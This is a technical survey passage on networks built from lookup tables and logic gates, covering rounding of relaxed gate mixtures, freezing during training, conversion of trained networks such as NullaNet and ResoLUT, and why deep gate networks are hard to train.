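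HGQ-LUT also learns how many bits each connection uses. Training starts with every possible connection and adds a penalty for the estimated size of the tables. When the number of bits on a connection reaches zero, the connection disappears. Training therefore determines the wiring and the precision together, whereas in LogicNets the wiring is random and the designer sets the precision.

Binary inputs are a weakness here too. Sun and colleagues tried to estimate the angle of a particle's track from 350 detector bits, and a network made only of one-input tables was much less accurate than an arithmetic network. They suspect that a single bit carries too little information for a table of its own, which agrees with the calculation above. A network with ordinary layers at the start and tables at the end matched the arithmetic one.

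In HGQ-LUT, an input too large for its bits wraps around to the bottom of the range, so a single table row can stand for several widely separated values. *LEAF* (Cox, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changed this to keep such inputs at the top of the range.

LEAF extends one-input tables to transformers. On jet tagging with 32 particles per jet, it reached 78.8%, compared with 77.0% for an earlier transformer without tables. Its tables replace the layers that multiply changing values by fixed weights, but not attention, which multiplies pairs of changing values to determine how strongly one particle influences another. A single layer of these tables cannot compute a product of two inputs, because that product is not a sum of one-input functions. Cox and colleagues therefore leave that step as ordinary arithmetic.

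## Rounding a relaxed network to tables after training

A network trained with mixtures of gates must still be rounded before its units are tables. The standard method, which Petersen and colleagues introduced together with the mixtures, is argmax rounding, in which every unit keeps the gate with the largest weight and drops the other 15. All units are rounded at once, each independently of the others, without using the data or the loss. Methods that train rows or Walsh coefficients also round each unit separately.

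One argument for argmax rounding is that it gives the most probable circuit. If the shares in each unit are probabilities and each unit's gate is drawn independently, a circuit's probability is the product of its gates' shares, which is largest when every unit uses the gate with the largest share. But the most probable circuit need not be typical. With 100 units whose leading gates each have a share of 0.9, that circuit has probability 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, and a random draw would usually differ from it in about ten units.

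### When a unit rounds to the wrong gate

Argmax rounding can go wrong even within a single unit. Rüttgers and colleagues give the example of a unit with a share of 0.4 on "copy A", 0.3 on "copy B" and 0.3 on OR:

| A | B | Soft output | Copy A | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The unit behaves most like OR, but argmax rounding turns it into "copy A". In row 01, "copy B" and OR both output 1 and together hold a share of 0.6, but "copy A" has a larger share than either of them alone. Rounding the four row values instead gives OR. One can also round a trained gate mixture this way, since its row values are weighted sums of the gates' outputs.

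This kind of error may matter more in deep networks. Rüttgers and colleagues trained convolutional logic networks on CIFAR-100 at five times their original depth. The gate mixture was only a few points less accurate than the row version before rounding, but after rounding the row version was more than 1.3 times as accurate. The two versions also trained differently, so the choice of rounding rule may not explain the whole difference.

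### How far performance moves, and how good the result is

The discretisation gap is usually small at the end of training. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, the gap on CIFAR-10 was substantial early in training, before the units had converged, and very small later. Yousefi and colleagues put the possible loss of accuracy at 3%.

A small gap does not show that rounding picked good tables, because the relaxed network may itself be poor, or a different set of gates might do better. Gerlach (2026), in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, therefore defines a discrete optimality gap, which is the expected loss of the rounded network minus that of the best possible choice of gates. It is the sum of three terms:

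optimality gap = (best relaxed − best discrete) + (trained relaxed − best relaxed) + (rounded − trained relaxed)

The last term is the discretisation gap. The first term is never positive, because the relaxed networks include every discrete one, and the second is never negative. Suppose the best relaxed network has a loss of 0.20, the best discrete network 0.22, and the trained network 0.25 both before and after rounding. Then the discretisation gap is 0, but the optimality gap is −0.02 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.03. A hard forward pass removes the selection gap, but not necessarily the optimality gap.

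The optimality gap is hard to measure in practice. A network of 100 two-input units has 16^100 possible choices of gates, too many to search exhaustively for the best one.

### Gerlach's theorem in a worked case

Rounding seems safe when every unit strongly prefers one gate. Gerlach proves that this confidence guarantees nothing, even if the relaxed network is optimal.

Suppose a label is 1 with probability 0.64 and 0 otherwise, whatever the input. Under squared error the best prediction is 0.64, and any other prediction p adds (p − 0.64)² to the expected error. The network has 100 units, and its output is 0.064 times the sum of their outputs. Each unit has a share of 0.1 on "always 1" and 0.9 on "always 0", so it outputs 0.1 in the relaxed network. These outputs add up to 10, so the network makes the optimal prediction of 0.64.

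Argmax rounding sets every unit to "always 0". The network then predicts 0, which adds 0.64² = 0.4096 to the error, even though "always 0" had a probability of 90% in each unit. Setting any ten units to 1 and the other 90 to 0 would also give 0.64, so a perfect discrete network exists.

Adding units makes each one more confident and leaves the error unchanged:

| Units | Share of "always 0" | Entropy of each unit | Relaxed output | Rounded output | Added error |
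|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.4096 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.4096 |
| 10,000 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.4096 |

With 1,000 units, each needs to output only 0.01 for the sum to reach 10. Rounding then changes each unit by a tenth as much as before but changes ten times as many units, so the sum always falls from 10 to 0. Kim points out that the units' errors add up in the class scores and can partly cancel when their signs differ. In Gerlach's construction, all the errors have the same sign, so none cancel.

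Random rounding would add, on average, less than a tenth of the error that argmax rounding adds here. If each of the 100 units became 1 with probability 0.1, the number of ones would have mean 10 and variance 9, so the expected added error would be 0.064² · 9 ≈ 0.037. Rounding by rows gives the same result as argmax rounding, because all four rows of every unit hold 0.1.

The theorem also covers cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With the same labels, rounding the score from its best value to 0 raises the expected cross-entropy from 0.653 to 0.693.

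The example is artificial because its units ignore their inputs. In a classifier, rounding could also lower every class's count by the same amount, without changing which class has the highest count. Testing the rounded network would easily reveal the error, since the discretisation gap here is itself 0.4096. But the theorem shows that the units' confidence can't substitute for that test.

### Choosing gates by their effect on the loss

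Researchers in neural architecture search, which automates the design of ordinary networks, met the same problem earlier. One popular method, DARTS, mixes several candidate operations on each connection with softmax weights and keeps the operation with the largest weight. *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) found that the operation with the largest weight is often not the most useful one. In one test, each of 14 connections had two candidates, a convolution and an operation that passes the input along unchanged. The pass-through operation had the larger weight on 12 connections, but the network was more accurate with the convolution on 7 of the 14.

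Their remedy was to remove each operation in turn, keep the one whose removal hurt accuracy most, and train the network for a few epochs before deciding the next connection. This reduced the average test error on CIFAR-10 from 3.00% to 2.61%. The procedure is practical for a few connections but not for a logic gate network. Compact-S, one of the networks in Gerlach's experiments, has 160,000 units in its last two layers alone, so testing 16 gates for each unit would take 2.56 million evaluations. Yousefi and colleagues also note that architecture search can retrain the chosen operations afterwards, but a fixed logic gate has no parameters left to retrain.

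Gerlach first describes an ideal rule that fixes the units one at a time. Each unit gets the gate with the lowest expected loss when the gates of all units not yet fixed are drawn at random from their shares. The finished circuit's loss is never higher than the average loss of a randomly drawn circuit. In the 100-unit example, the rule sets units 6, 16, 26 and so on up to 96 to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives exactly ten ones, the optimum. For a real network, the rule would require averaging over an astronomical number of circuits.

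A cheap approximation is a first-order score. For unit i and candidate gate k it is

S(k) = average over examples of (∂L/∂aᵢ) · (aᵢₖ − aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the unit's current soft output and aᵢₖ is its output under gate k. The derivative measures how the loss responds to a small change in the unit's output, and the bracket is the change in output that gate k would cause. If the score is negative, fixing the unit to k is predicted to lower the loss. Backpropagation already supplies the derivative, so scoring all 16 gates requires no further runs of the network.

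The approximation is good only for small changes. Suppose one unit in the example is already fixed to 0, so the prediction has dropped from 0.64 to 0.6336. The two choices for the next unit have these effects:

| Fix the next unit to | Change in its output | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (argmax) | −0.1 | +0.00008 | +0.00012 |
| Always 1 | +0.9 | −0.0007 | +0.0026 |

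For the argmax gate, the score has the right sign and roughly the right size. For the other gate, the score indicates an improvement because the prediction is slightly too low and a small increase would help. But this gate raises the prediction so far past 0.64 that the loss increases.

### What predicts the cost of fixing a gate

Gerlach found the same pattern in trained networks. The experiments used two small convolutional designs on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds each. Compact-S has one gate per convolutional kernel and learns its wiring, while TreeLogicNet-S has a tree of seven gates per kernel and fixed random wiring. Gerlach fixed one unit at a time, left the rest of the network relaxed, and measured the change in validation loss.

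The table below gives the rank correlation between each predictor and the measured change. A value of 1 means the predictor puts the units in exactly the right order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. "Best-scoring gate" means that Gerlach fixed the unit to whichever of the 16 gates had the lowest score.

| Network | Layer | Entropy, argmax gate | Score, argmax gate | Score, best-scoring gate |
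|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact-S | 1 | 0.30 | 0.74 | −0.58 |
| Compact-S | 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | −0.63 |
| Compact-S | 3 | 0.28 | 0.87 | −0.30 |
| Compact-S | 4 | 0.05 | 0.99 | −0.24 |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 1 | 0.45 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 2 | 0.26 | 0.77 | −0.29 |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 3 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| TreeLogicNet-S | 4 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.45 |

Entropy is a poor predictor of how much the network gets worse when a unit is rounded, especially in the later layers. One reason may be that entropy depends only on the gates' shares and not on what the gates do. A unit split evenly between AND and "copy A" has a high entropy, but the two gates differ only on the input (1, 0). If that input never occurs, rounding to either gate leaves the unit's output unchanged.

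The score works well for the argmax gate. When Gerlach used it to choose a gate instead, the correlation was negative in six of the eight layers, so the loss tended to rise most for the units with the best scores. This is largely because searching for the lowest score favours large changes in a unit's output, where the score is least reliable. The median squared change was 0.0000029 for argmax gates and 0.42 for best-scoring gates, or changes of about 0.002 and 0.65.

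Adding a second-order term for the curvature of the loss reduced the typical error, but large changes remained hard to predict. Gerlach also tried accepting the best-scoring gate only where it barely changed the output. These choices often seemed to beat argmax, but the advantage disappeared when Gerlach chose the gates on one half of the validation data and tested them on the other. Despite the theorem, argmax is therefore the best practical way to choose a gate in these experiments.

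The score still cannot certify a network in which every unit has been rounded, because it measures the effect of rounding one unit while the others stay soft. In the theorem, the damage comes from many small changes that add up in the same direction.

### Freezing gates during training

If some units become fixed gates before training ends, the others can still adapt to compensate, which is impossible if all units are fixed at once. Suppose one fixes 80 of the 100 units in the example to 0 and continues training. The other 20 must supply the whole sum of 10, so their average share of "always 1" rises to 0.5. If one then fixes ten more to 0, the last ten have to move to 1, and the network reaches an optimal set of gates.

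In *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026) freeze one layer at a time. They track the average entropy of the first convolutional layer, round that layer once its entropy stops changing, and then do the same for the next. The final, non-convolutional layers stay relaxed until the end. This order suits their networks because the convolutional layers settle sooner, and each later layer then trains on the bits it will receive in the finished network. With four layers frozen, training ran 1.8 times as fast.

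On CIFAR-10, their small network reached 65.27% without freezing and 66.87% with it. Freezing a layer at fixed intervals did nearly as well, reaching 66.57% with one layer every 10,000 steps and 66.24% with one every 20,000. In a larger network with six layers, freezing more layers steadily narrowed the discretisation gap, but freezing as many as possible did not give the best final accuracy. Wang, Mao and colleagues suggest that early freezing leaves the network too little room to keep learning.

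Gerlach compared this layer-by-layer method with freezing single units and with freezing all of them at once. The task-aware version computes the score of each unit's argmax gate every 1,000 steps and freezes the unit when a running average of the score has been negative three times in a row. Another version freezes a unit when its entropy stops changing. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-10 in per cent:

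| Method | Compact-S | Compact-S, wiring search stopped | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S | TreeLogicNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding at the end | 64.63 | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 | 70.49 |
| All units at once | 66.41 | 66.12 | 69.26 | 60.50 | 71.15 |
| By unit, task-aware | 66.25 | 65.93 | 69.34 | 60.76 | 71.31 |
| By unit, entropy | 64.11 | 63.88 | 68.47 | 59.97 | 70.95 |
| By layer, entropy | 64.10 | 65.99 | 67.67 | 60.63 | 71.44 |

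In the Compact networks, freezing could begin after 400,000 of 600,000 training steps. Each candidate gate in a unit of these networks has its own pair of inputs, and training keeps replacing unsuccessful candidates with random new ones. The column for stopped wiring search shows the results when this search stops as freezing begins, which raised the layer-by-layer result from 64.10% to 65.99%. Wang, Mao and colleagues also stop the search at that point, so the higher figure is the fairer test of their method.

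#### Adaptation matters more than the schedule

Freezing all units at once improved Compact-S by 1.8 points over rounding at the end, and results had a standard deviation across seeds of at most 0.6 points. Task-aware freezing came within 0.2 points of that result, too small a difference to show which is better. Freezing all units after 200,000, 300,000 or 400,000 steps gave similar results of 66.27%, 66.17% and 66.41%. Gerlach concludes that adapting to discrete computation is an important source of the improvement, and that carefully scheduling individual units does not reliably add to it.

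In this comparison, Gerlach describes the simplest method as fixing all units, but does not specify what continues to train afterwards. If nothing did, there would be no adaptation to explain the gain. The most likely candidates are the last two layers, which Wang, Mao and colleagues also leave relaxed.

Freezing units by entropy was no better than rounding at the end on Compact-S. It froze most units in the deeper layers early and left many in the first layer soft, so the deeper units could no longer adapt when the first layer became discrete. Freezing from the input towards the output, or freezing all units early, avoids this.

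Running discrete gates during training does not seem to be enough by itself. Kim's CAGE uses a hard forward pass and estimated gradients. Compared with rounding at the end, it did worse on Compact-S, reaching only 63.32%, and slightly better on the other three networks. With freezing, the units still in training receive actual bits from the frozen layers below them but remain soft themselves, so their own gradients need no straight-through estimate. That combination may explain freezing's advantage on Compact-S, but Gerlach did not test it separately.

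## Fitting tables to a network that was trained without them

The units of an ordinary network add up weighted real numbers, so they have no tables to round. Each unit usually takes the whole previous layer as input. Even with one bit per input, a unit with 100 inputs would need a table of 2^100 rows, or about 1.3 × 10^30. MNIST's 60,000 training images can reach at most 60,000 of those rows.

Only the weighted sum is easy to put into tables, because it splits into parts. Wu (2019), in *TableNet*, divides the input x into k groups and uses

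Wx + b = Σᵢ (Wx⁽ⁱ⁾ + b/k)

where x⁽ⁱ⁾ keeps the i-th group and sets everything else to zero. For a one-layer MNIST classifier with three bits per pixel, 56 groups of 14 pixels need 56 tables of 16,384 rows each. The classifier uses each table three times, once per bit of precision, and is about as accurate as the original. But each row holds ten partial class scores, so a reader gets 168 numbers to add for each class and no rule. The trick also stops at the next nonlinear step, which does not split into a sum.

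### Recording the rows that occur

Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram (2018), in *NullaNet*, keep only the rows that the data produce:

1. Train a network whose hidden units output +1 or −1, with a straight-through estimator for the sign function. The weights remain real numbers.
2. Run all the training examples through the finished network and record each neuron's input pattern and output.
3. Mark every pattern that did not occur as a don't-care row.
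4. Let a logic minimiser find a short DNF that reproduces the recorded rows.

The number of recorded rows now grows with the size of the training set instead of doubling with each additional input. The first layer reads real numbers and the last layer outputs them, so both still use ordinary arithmetic.

The three-input neuron from the section on enumeration, which outputs 1 when 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ is at least 2, shows what can go wrong. Suppose the training data produce only four of its eight input patterns:

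| x₁x₂x₃ | Recorded? | Neuron | Rule "x₁" | Rule "x₂" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | no | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rules "x₁" and "x₂" both fit the record perfectly and are equally short, which gives a minimiser no basis for choosing between them. On the unrecorded rows, "x₁" differs from the neuron once and "x₂" differs three times.

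*Accuracy recovery* (Costamagna and De Micheli, 2023) calls such rows "don't knows", which is more accurate than "don't cares". Their inputs are only missing from the record and may well turn up later. If they do, each has a right output.

Minimisers fill these rows by proximity. As Nazemi and colleagues explain, an unrecorded row typically gets the same output as the recorded rows close to it. This works if patterns that differ in one bit usually have the same output. A weighted sum over 100 inputs should mostly behave this way, since flipping one bit changes the sum by only one weight. The method fails for a parity function, which outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, because a row's nearest neighbours always have the opposite output.

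#### How much accuracy the unrecorded rows cost

Nazemi and colleagues converted two MNIST networks. In one with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, they replaced the second and third hidden layers. In a small convolutional network, they replaced the second convolution. The test accuracies in per cent were:

| Network | Ordinary activations | Binary activations | After recording and minimising |
|---|---|---|---|
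| Three hidden layers | 98.27 | 96.89 | 97.01 |
| Convolutional | 99.00 | 98.21 | 97.92 |

Binarising the activations lowered the score by more than the conversion, which changed it by 12 images out of 10,000 in one network and 29 in the other.

The converted network gives the same outputs as the binary one on the training images. Every neuron in the first replaced layer reproduces its recorded rows, so the next layer also receives only recorded patterns. On a new image, the outputs may differ. All 100 neurons of a layer read the same 100 bits, so a pattern that is new to one of them is new to all. If some of them output a different bit from the original network, the next layer receives a different pattern than it would have in the original.

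Most test images probably produce patterns that did not occur in training. Fišer and Schmidt's *New Stories on the Structural Bias in Logic Synthesis* describes a similar MNIST network with 100 binary inputs and outputs per layer and 60,000 specified rows. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so apparently nearly every image produced its own pattern. If test images do the same, the accuracy of such networks on them depends almost entirely on filled-in rows, and the small losses reported by Nazemi and colleagues are good evidence that filling by proximity suits this kind of neuron. The rules are long, however. When each neuron was minimised separately, Fišer and Schmidt's two layers still needed 11,097 and 6,409 AND terms, or about 111 and 64 per neuron.

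With small tables, the unrecorded rows matter much less. In *ReducedLUT*, Cassidy, Andronic and colleagues (2024) took fully enumerated networks, mostly with 12-bit tables, and put random values in every row that the training data never reached. Accuracy fell by 0.03 and 0.16 points on two jet-tagging networks and by 0.34 points on MNIST. When they instead chose the values that made the tables easiest to compress, accuracy fell by at most 0.01 points. They suggest Occam's razor as one interpretation, since a table that compresses well tends to continue the pattern of its recorded rows.

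### Recorded tables as explanations

*Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) uses recorded rows to describe a network rather than replace it. The networks take scores between 0 and 1 for named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing. A concept's relevance to a class is the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, and a softmax turns these sums into shares. The training loss includes the entropy of these shares, which pushes the network to rely on a few concepts per class.

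After training, they drop the concepts with low relevance, round the remaining scores and the network's output at 0.5, and write down one row per example. They call the result an empirical truth table because it can contain the same row many times and lack others. It can also list different outputs for the same inputs. For example, the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9) both round to 01, but the network uses the unrounded scores and may give the two examples different outputs.

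Each row with output 1 becomes an AND of concepts and negated concepts, and the rule joins these terms with OR. Barbiero and colleagues add the terms in order of how many examples they cover, as long as accuracy on separate validation data improves. A combination that never occurred contributes no term, so the rule is false for it. NullaNet's minimiser would instead give that combination the output of nearby rows.

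On unseen data, the rules agreed with the network 79.1% of the time for predicting recovery in intensive care, 90.9% for classifying countries as electoral democracies, 99.6% for telling odd digits from even ones, and 99.9% for identifying 200 bird species. The last figure may overstate how well the method works, because if the comparison treats each species separately, a rule that is always false would already agree on about 99.5% of images. In the intensive-care task, the rule disagrees with the network for about one patient in five, which is too often to treat the rule as a statement of what the network computes.

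### When each neuron learns alone

In *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks*, Brudermueller, Shung and colleagues (2020) started with networks trained with ordinary real-valued activations, then rounded the activations. For each neuron, they trained a random forest, a group of decision trees whose predictions are combined by vote, to predict the neuron's rounded output from the rounded outputs of the layer below. They then translated the forests into logic gates and connected them. A decision tree branches only on inputs that help its prediction, so an input pattern missing from the recorded data follows the same branches as recorded patterns that have the same values for those inputs.

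One small network, with hidden layers of five, four and three neurons, predicted whether patients with gastrointestinal bleeding needed hospital treatment. Its accuracy stayed at 83.28% under one rounding scheme and fell to 77.65% under a finer one. A larger network predicted how long patients with HIV would survive. Its accuracy fell from 75.58% to 37.69% and 39.39% under the two schemes, compared with 33.33% for guessing.

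The forests may not be the cause of all of this. A direct translation of the larger network's arithmetic, without any forests, scored 34.97% even with 32 bits per value, where rounding should hardly matter. The procedure does have a weakness, though, because each forest is trained on the original network's activations but receives the outputs of other forests in the finished circuit. Its training data don't include those forests' errors.

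### Replacing a residual network layer by layer

*ResoLUT*, published in November 2026, changes this. It converts a trained network, the teacher, from the first layer to the last, and trains each new layer on the actual outputs of the layers already converted.

Each teacher is a residual network, a common type of image classifier in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. The values passed between blocks are therefore a running sum, called the residual stream. The teachers have 8 to 56 layers and use real numbers throughout, but their training prepares them for the conversion. Each output of a convolution inside a block depends on only 32 input channels, which makes it easier to imitate, and noise added during training makes the network less sensitive to small errors.

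A table layer replaces a convolution in four steps:

1. It compares every input value with fixed thresholds, 15 of them in most layers, and so turns it into a thermometer code. A window of 3 × 3 positions in one input channel gives 135 bits.
2. Small trees of tables read 16 of these bits each. Four tables take four bits apiece, and a fifth takes their four outputs. A tree stores 5 × 16 = 80 bits, where a single table over the same inputs would need 65,536.
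3. For each output channel, the layer counts the ones from all five tables of all the channel's trees. With the usual 256 trees, the count n lies between 0 and 1,280.
4. It converts the count into an estimate of the convolution's output, y = a(n − μ)/σ + b, where μ and σ are the count's mean and standard deviation before training, and a and b are learned.

Suppose μ is 640, σ is 40, a is 0.1 and b is 0. A count of 660 then gives a correction of 0.05, which moves a value of 2.30 in the stream to 2.35. A network that passes on a single bit per channel could only keep that bit or flip it. In the finished network, the stream and all the sums are integers.

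#### Wiring from the teacher

*ResoLUT* uses the teacher and 512 training images to fix the connections before training any tables. A convolution's output is a sum of one contribution per input channel, so the method measures the standard deviation of each contribution and divides the trees among the channels in proportion. If the standard deviations for three channels were 3, 1 and 0, the channels would get 192, 64 and 0 of the 256 trees.

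Each tree then draws its 16 bits at random from its channel, favoring bits that correlate more strongly with the channel's contribution. The method inverts bits with a negative correlation. It gives each of the four lower tables bits from four different positions, because a table that read two bits from the same value's thermometer code would have at least four don't-care rows among its 16.

#### Training one layer at a time

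While a new layer learns, the layers before it are finished tables and the layers after it are still the teacher's. Each table row has a trained score between −1 and 1, whose sign sets the row's bit. The forward pass uses the bits, and the backward pass uses the plain finite difference described earlier. The loss has three parts:

L = ½ · (classification error) + ½ · (distance from the teacher's class scores) + ½ · (error in the layer's own output)

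The third part compares the new layer with the convolution it replaces, on the same input. Without this comparison, the eight-layer network scored 90.68% on CIFAR-10 instead of about 92%.

The third part alone would not correct errors from earlier layers, though, because a faulty input also changes the layer's target. The correction has to come from the two parts computed from the network's final output. They train the new tables directly and also keep adjusting the teacher's remaining layers at a low learning rate, so each convolution has already adapted to the errors from earlier layers by the time tables replace it.

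The method is therefore a hybrid. It takes its wiring and training targets from a network without tables, but learns the tables' contents directly by gradient descent, with a hard forward pass. It never fills a table by listing a trained neuron's outputs. The one exception is the final layer of the ImageNet networks, whose table entries are computed without training. Each entry is the teacher's weight times the average feature value for that entry's address, rounded to an integer.

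### What the conversion loses

Because the forward pass is hard, *ResoLUT* has no discretisation gap in its tables. The loss that remains is the distance to the teacher. ImageNet-64, the largest of the three datasets, has small versions of photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Dataset | Layers | Teacher | Tables | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.42 | 92.32 | 1.10 |
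| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 96.81 | 95.59 | 1.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 96.98 | 95.01 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 56 | 97.10 | 95.11 | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 73.26 | 71.21 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 81.20 | 78.16 | 3.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 81.67 | 78.21 | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 56 | 83.44 | 78.87 | 4.57 |
| ImageNet-64 | 20 | 50.87 | 48.35 | 2.52 |
| ImageNet-64 | 32 | 54.58 | 51.08 | 3.50 |
| ImageNet-64 | 56 | 58.30 | 53.69 | 4.61 |

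With twice as many trees, the 20-layer network reached 95.66% on CIFAR-10. This and the 78.87% on CIFAR-100 are the highest accuracies of any gate or table network in the paper's comparison. The most accurate gate network trained from scratch had reached 86.29% on CIFAR-10.

The accuracy loss grows with depth on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, it outweighs the teacher's improvement in networks deeper than 20 layers. On CIFAR-100, going from 20 to 32 layers improves accuracy by no more than the variation between seeds. A loss of 1.22 points raises the share of misclassified images from 3.19% to 4.41%, an increase of more than a third.

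The comparison with networks trained from scratch is also uneven. Most of the CIFAR teachers learned from a group of four large networks, and *ResoLUT* attributes most of its accuracy gains to better teachers. Part of the lead over earlier gate networks may therefore come from richer training targets rather than the form of the table layers.

#### With and without residual connections

One ablation on CIFAR-100 removed the residual connections from both networks, or only from the table network. These are the losses against the teacher in points:

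| Layers | Residuals in both | Residuals in neither | Residuals only in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 2.6 | about the same |
| 20 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 32 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 15.8 |

The losses in the first column differ somewhat from those in the main results, so the useful comparison is within each row. The last column shows the largest effect, but mostly because it removes residual connections from a teacher that depends on them. The middle column is a fairer test because its teacher never had residual connections and was almost as accurate (80.94% against 81.67% with 32 layers). In that comparison, residual connections reduce the loss by 1.8 points at 32 layers and make no difference at eight.

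The stream does not need to be precise. After five epochs of further training, the eight-layer CIFAR-10 network was as accurate with a three-bit stream as with a full-precision one. Accuracy fell by 0.83 points with two bits and by 4.85 with one. This was a single run at the depth where residual connections matter least, so deeper networks may need more bits.

A separate experiment tested the stream without any teacher. It used LILogic Net, a flat logic gate network that learns its own connections, with about 4,000 gates per layer on MNIST. With eight layers, the plain network scored only 61.6%. Three kinds of shortcut repaired most of the damage:

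| Shortcut | Accuracy with eight layers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6% |
| Gates may also read bits from two layers back | 92.5% |
| XOR of a layer's input and output | 96.2% |
| Counts added to an integer stream | 97.8% |

Most of the improvement thus comes from having any shortcut, even one that carries single bits, and the integer stream adds the last 1.6 points over the XOR. On CIFAR-10, the plain network fell to chance at six layers. With shortcuts, it stayed at 46–50%, still below the 53.7% of a single layer. In these flat networks, the stream prevents this collapse but does not make the extra layers useful.

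#### Wiring and tree shape

The teacher's wiring matters much more than the shape of the trees. The eight-layer CIFAR-10 network lost 15.6 points when random connections replaced the teacher's. In an initial check, one small network lost only 0.3 points when the fifth table was removed from every tree, which cut the number of tables by a fifth.

### What a reader gets

That last variant would be the easiest to read. Without the fifth table, each remaining table has 16 rows and takes comparisons as inputs, such as whether channel 7 exceeds its third threshold at the window's top left corner. A reader can rewrite such a table as a short rule about those comparisons.

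However, the rule explains little of the layer's output, because with the usual 256 trees the table contributes only one of 1,024 votes to a count. In general, a count has no short logical form. The network then scales the count and adds it to a sum that already contains the corrections from all earlier blocks. When a table in a late layer tests whether a channel exceeds a threshold, it is testing that sum.

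The number of tables is a further obstacle. The standard 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 has 6.39 million, which would take a person 74 days without a break to go through at one second each. The smallest version that *ResoLUT* reports in detail scores 90.04% and still has about 220,000 tables.

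## Why deep networks of tables are hard to train

Each gate in a logic gate network takes only two inputs, so the network needs several layers to combine many inputs. With twelve layers, one output can depend on up to 2^12 = 4,096 input bits. But the original logic gate networks performed well only up to six layers, according to *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. In deeper networks, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the layers, and information about the input gets lost in the forward pass.

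### Undecided units block the gradient

Suppose a unit starts with equal weights on all 16 gates, so that each gate has a share of 1/16. The 16 gates are all the ways of filling four rows with zeros and ones, so in any given row eight gates output 1 and eight output 0. The mixture's value in every row is therefore 0.5, and interpolating between the rows gives

y = 0.5 · [(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − a)b + a(1 − b) + ab] = 0.5

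because the four address weights always sum to 1. The output is 0.5 whatever a and b are, so ∂y/∂a and ∂y/∂b are both 0. The unit's own gate weights still have a gradient, but no gradient reaches the layer below.

Rüttgers and colleagues trace this to the fact that every gate's negation is also among the 16. If a gate f has the derivative d, its negation 1 − f has the derivative −d. The derivative of the mixture is therefore a sum over eight pairs:

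∂y/∂a = Σᵢ (pᵢ − p̄ᵢ) · ∂fᵢ/∂a

Here pᵢ is the share of gate i and p̄ᵢ is the share of its negation. Equal shares cancel exactly.

In practice, networks used to start with random weights, so the cancellation was incomplete. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, a typical derivative at b = 0.5 is about 0.15. This agrees with *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, which reports that each gate multiplies the size of the gradient by 0.1 to 0.2. Rüttgers and colleagues found that the gradient fell to 10^−34 in a 40-layer gate mixture. Adaptive optimisers rescale small gradients, but they divide by the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, commonly 10^−8, so a gradient of 10^−34 is still too small to change the weights.

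### Starting each unit as a pass-through

The remedy in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* is to start every unit close to the gate "copy A", with a share of about 0.9 on that gate and the rest spread evenly. Each of the other 15 gates then has a share of 0.1/15 ≈ 0.0067. Fourteen of them form seven pairs with equal shares, which cancel. Only "copy A" and its negation remain:

∂y/∂a = 0.9 − 0.0067 ≈ 0.893

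This holds for any a and b. Along a path of copied inputs, the derivatives multiply as follows:

| Layers | Random start, 0.2 per layer | Pass-through start, 0.893 per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00006 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 4 × 10^−9 | 0.26 |
| 40 | 10^−28 | 0.011 |
| 80 | 10^−56 | 0.0001 |

The share of "copy A" has to be high. *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* sets the weight of "copy A" to 5 and the others to 0, which gives a derivative of 0.90. Rüttgers and colleagues point out that a weight of 3 would lower the derivative to less than 0.55, which leaves under 0.001 of the gradient after twelve layers. But a high share for "copy A" slows the training of the other gates, because the gradient for a gate's weight is proportional to that gate's share. When "copy A" has a weight of 5, each other gate has a share of 0.006, so its gradient is about a tenth of what it would be if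 all 16 gates had equal shares.

The forward signal fades at the same rate as the gradient. The unit computes y = 0.053 + 0.893a, so each layer moves a value closer to 0.5. After 12 layers, a 1 becomes 0.63 and a 0 becomes 0.37. After 40 layers, they are 0.505 and 0.495.

Rüttgers and colleagues observed this collapse in new 40-layer networks and argue that it is useful. If both inputs of a late unit are near 0.5, its four address weights are near 0.25, so training changes the four rows by nearly equal amounts, and the unit remains a pass-through. The early layers settle first, their outputs move towards 0 and 1, and the next layers can then begin to learn.

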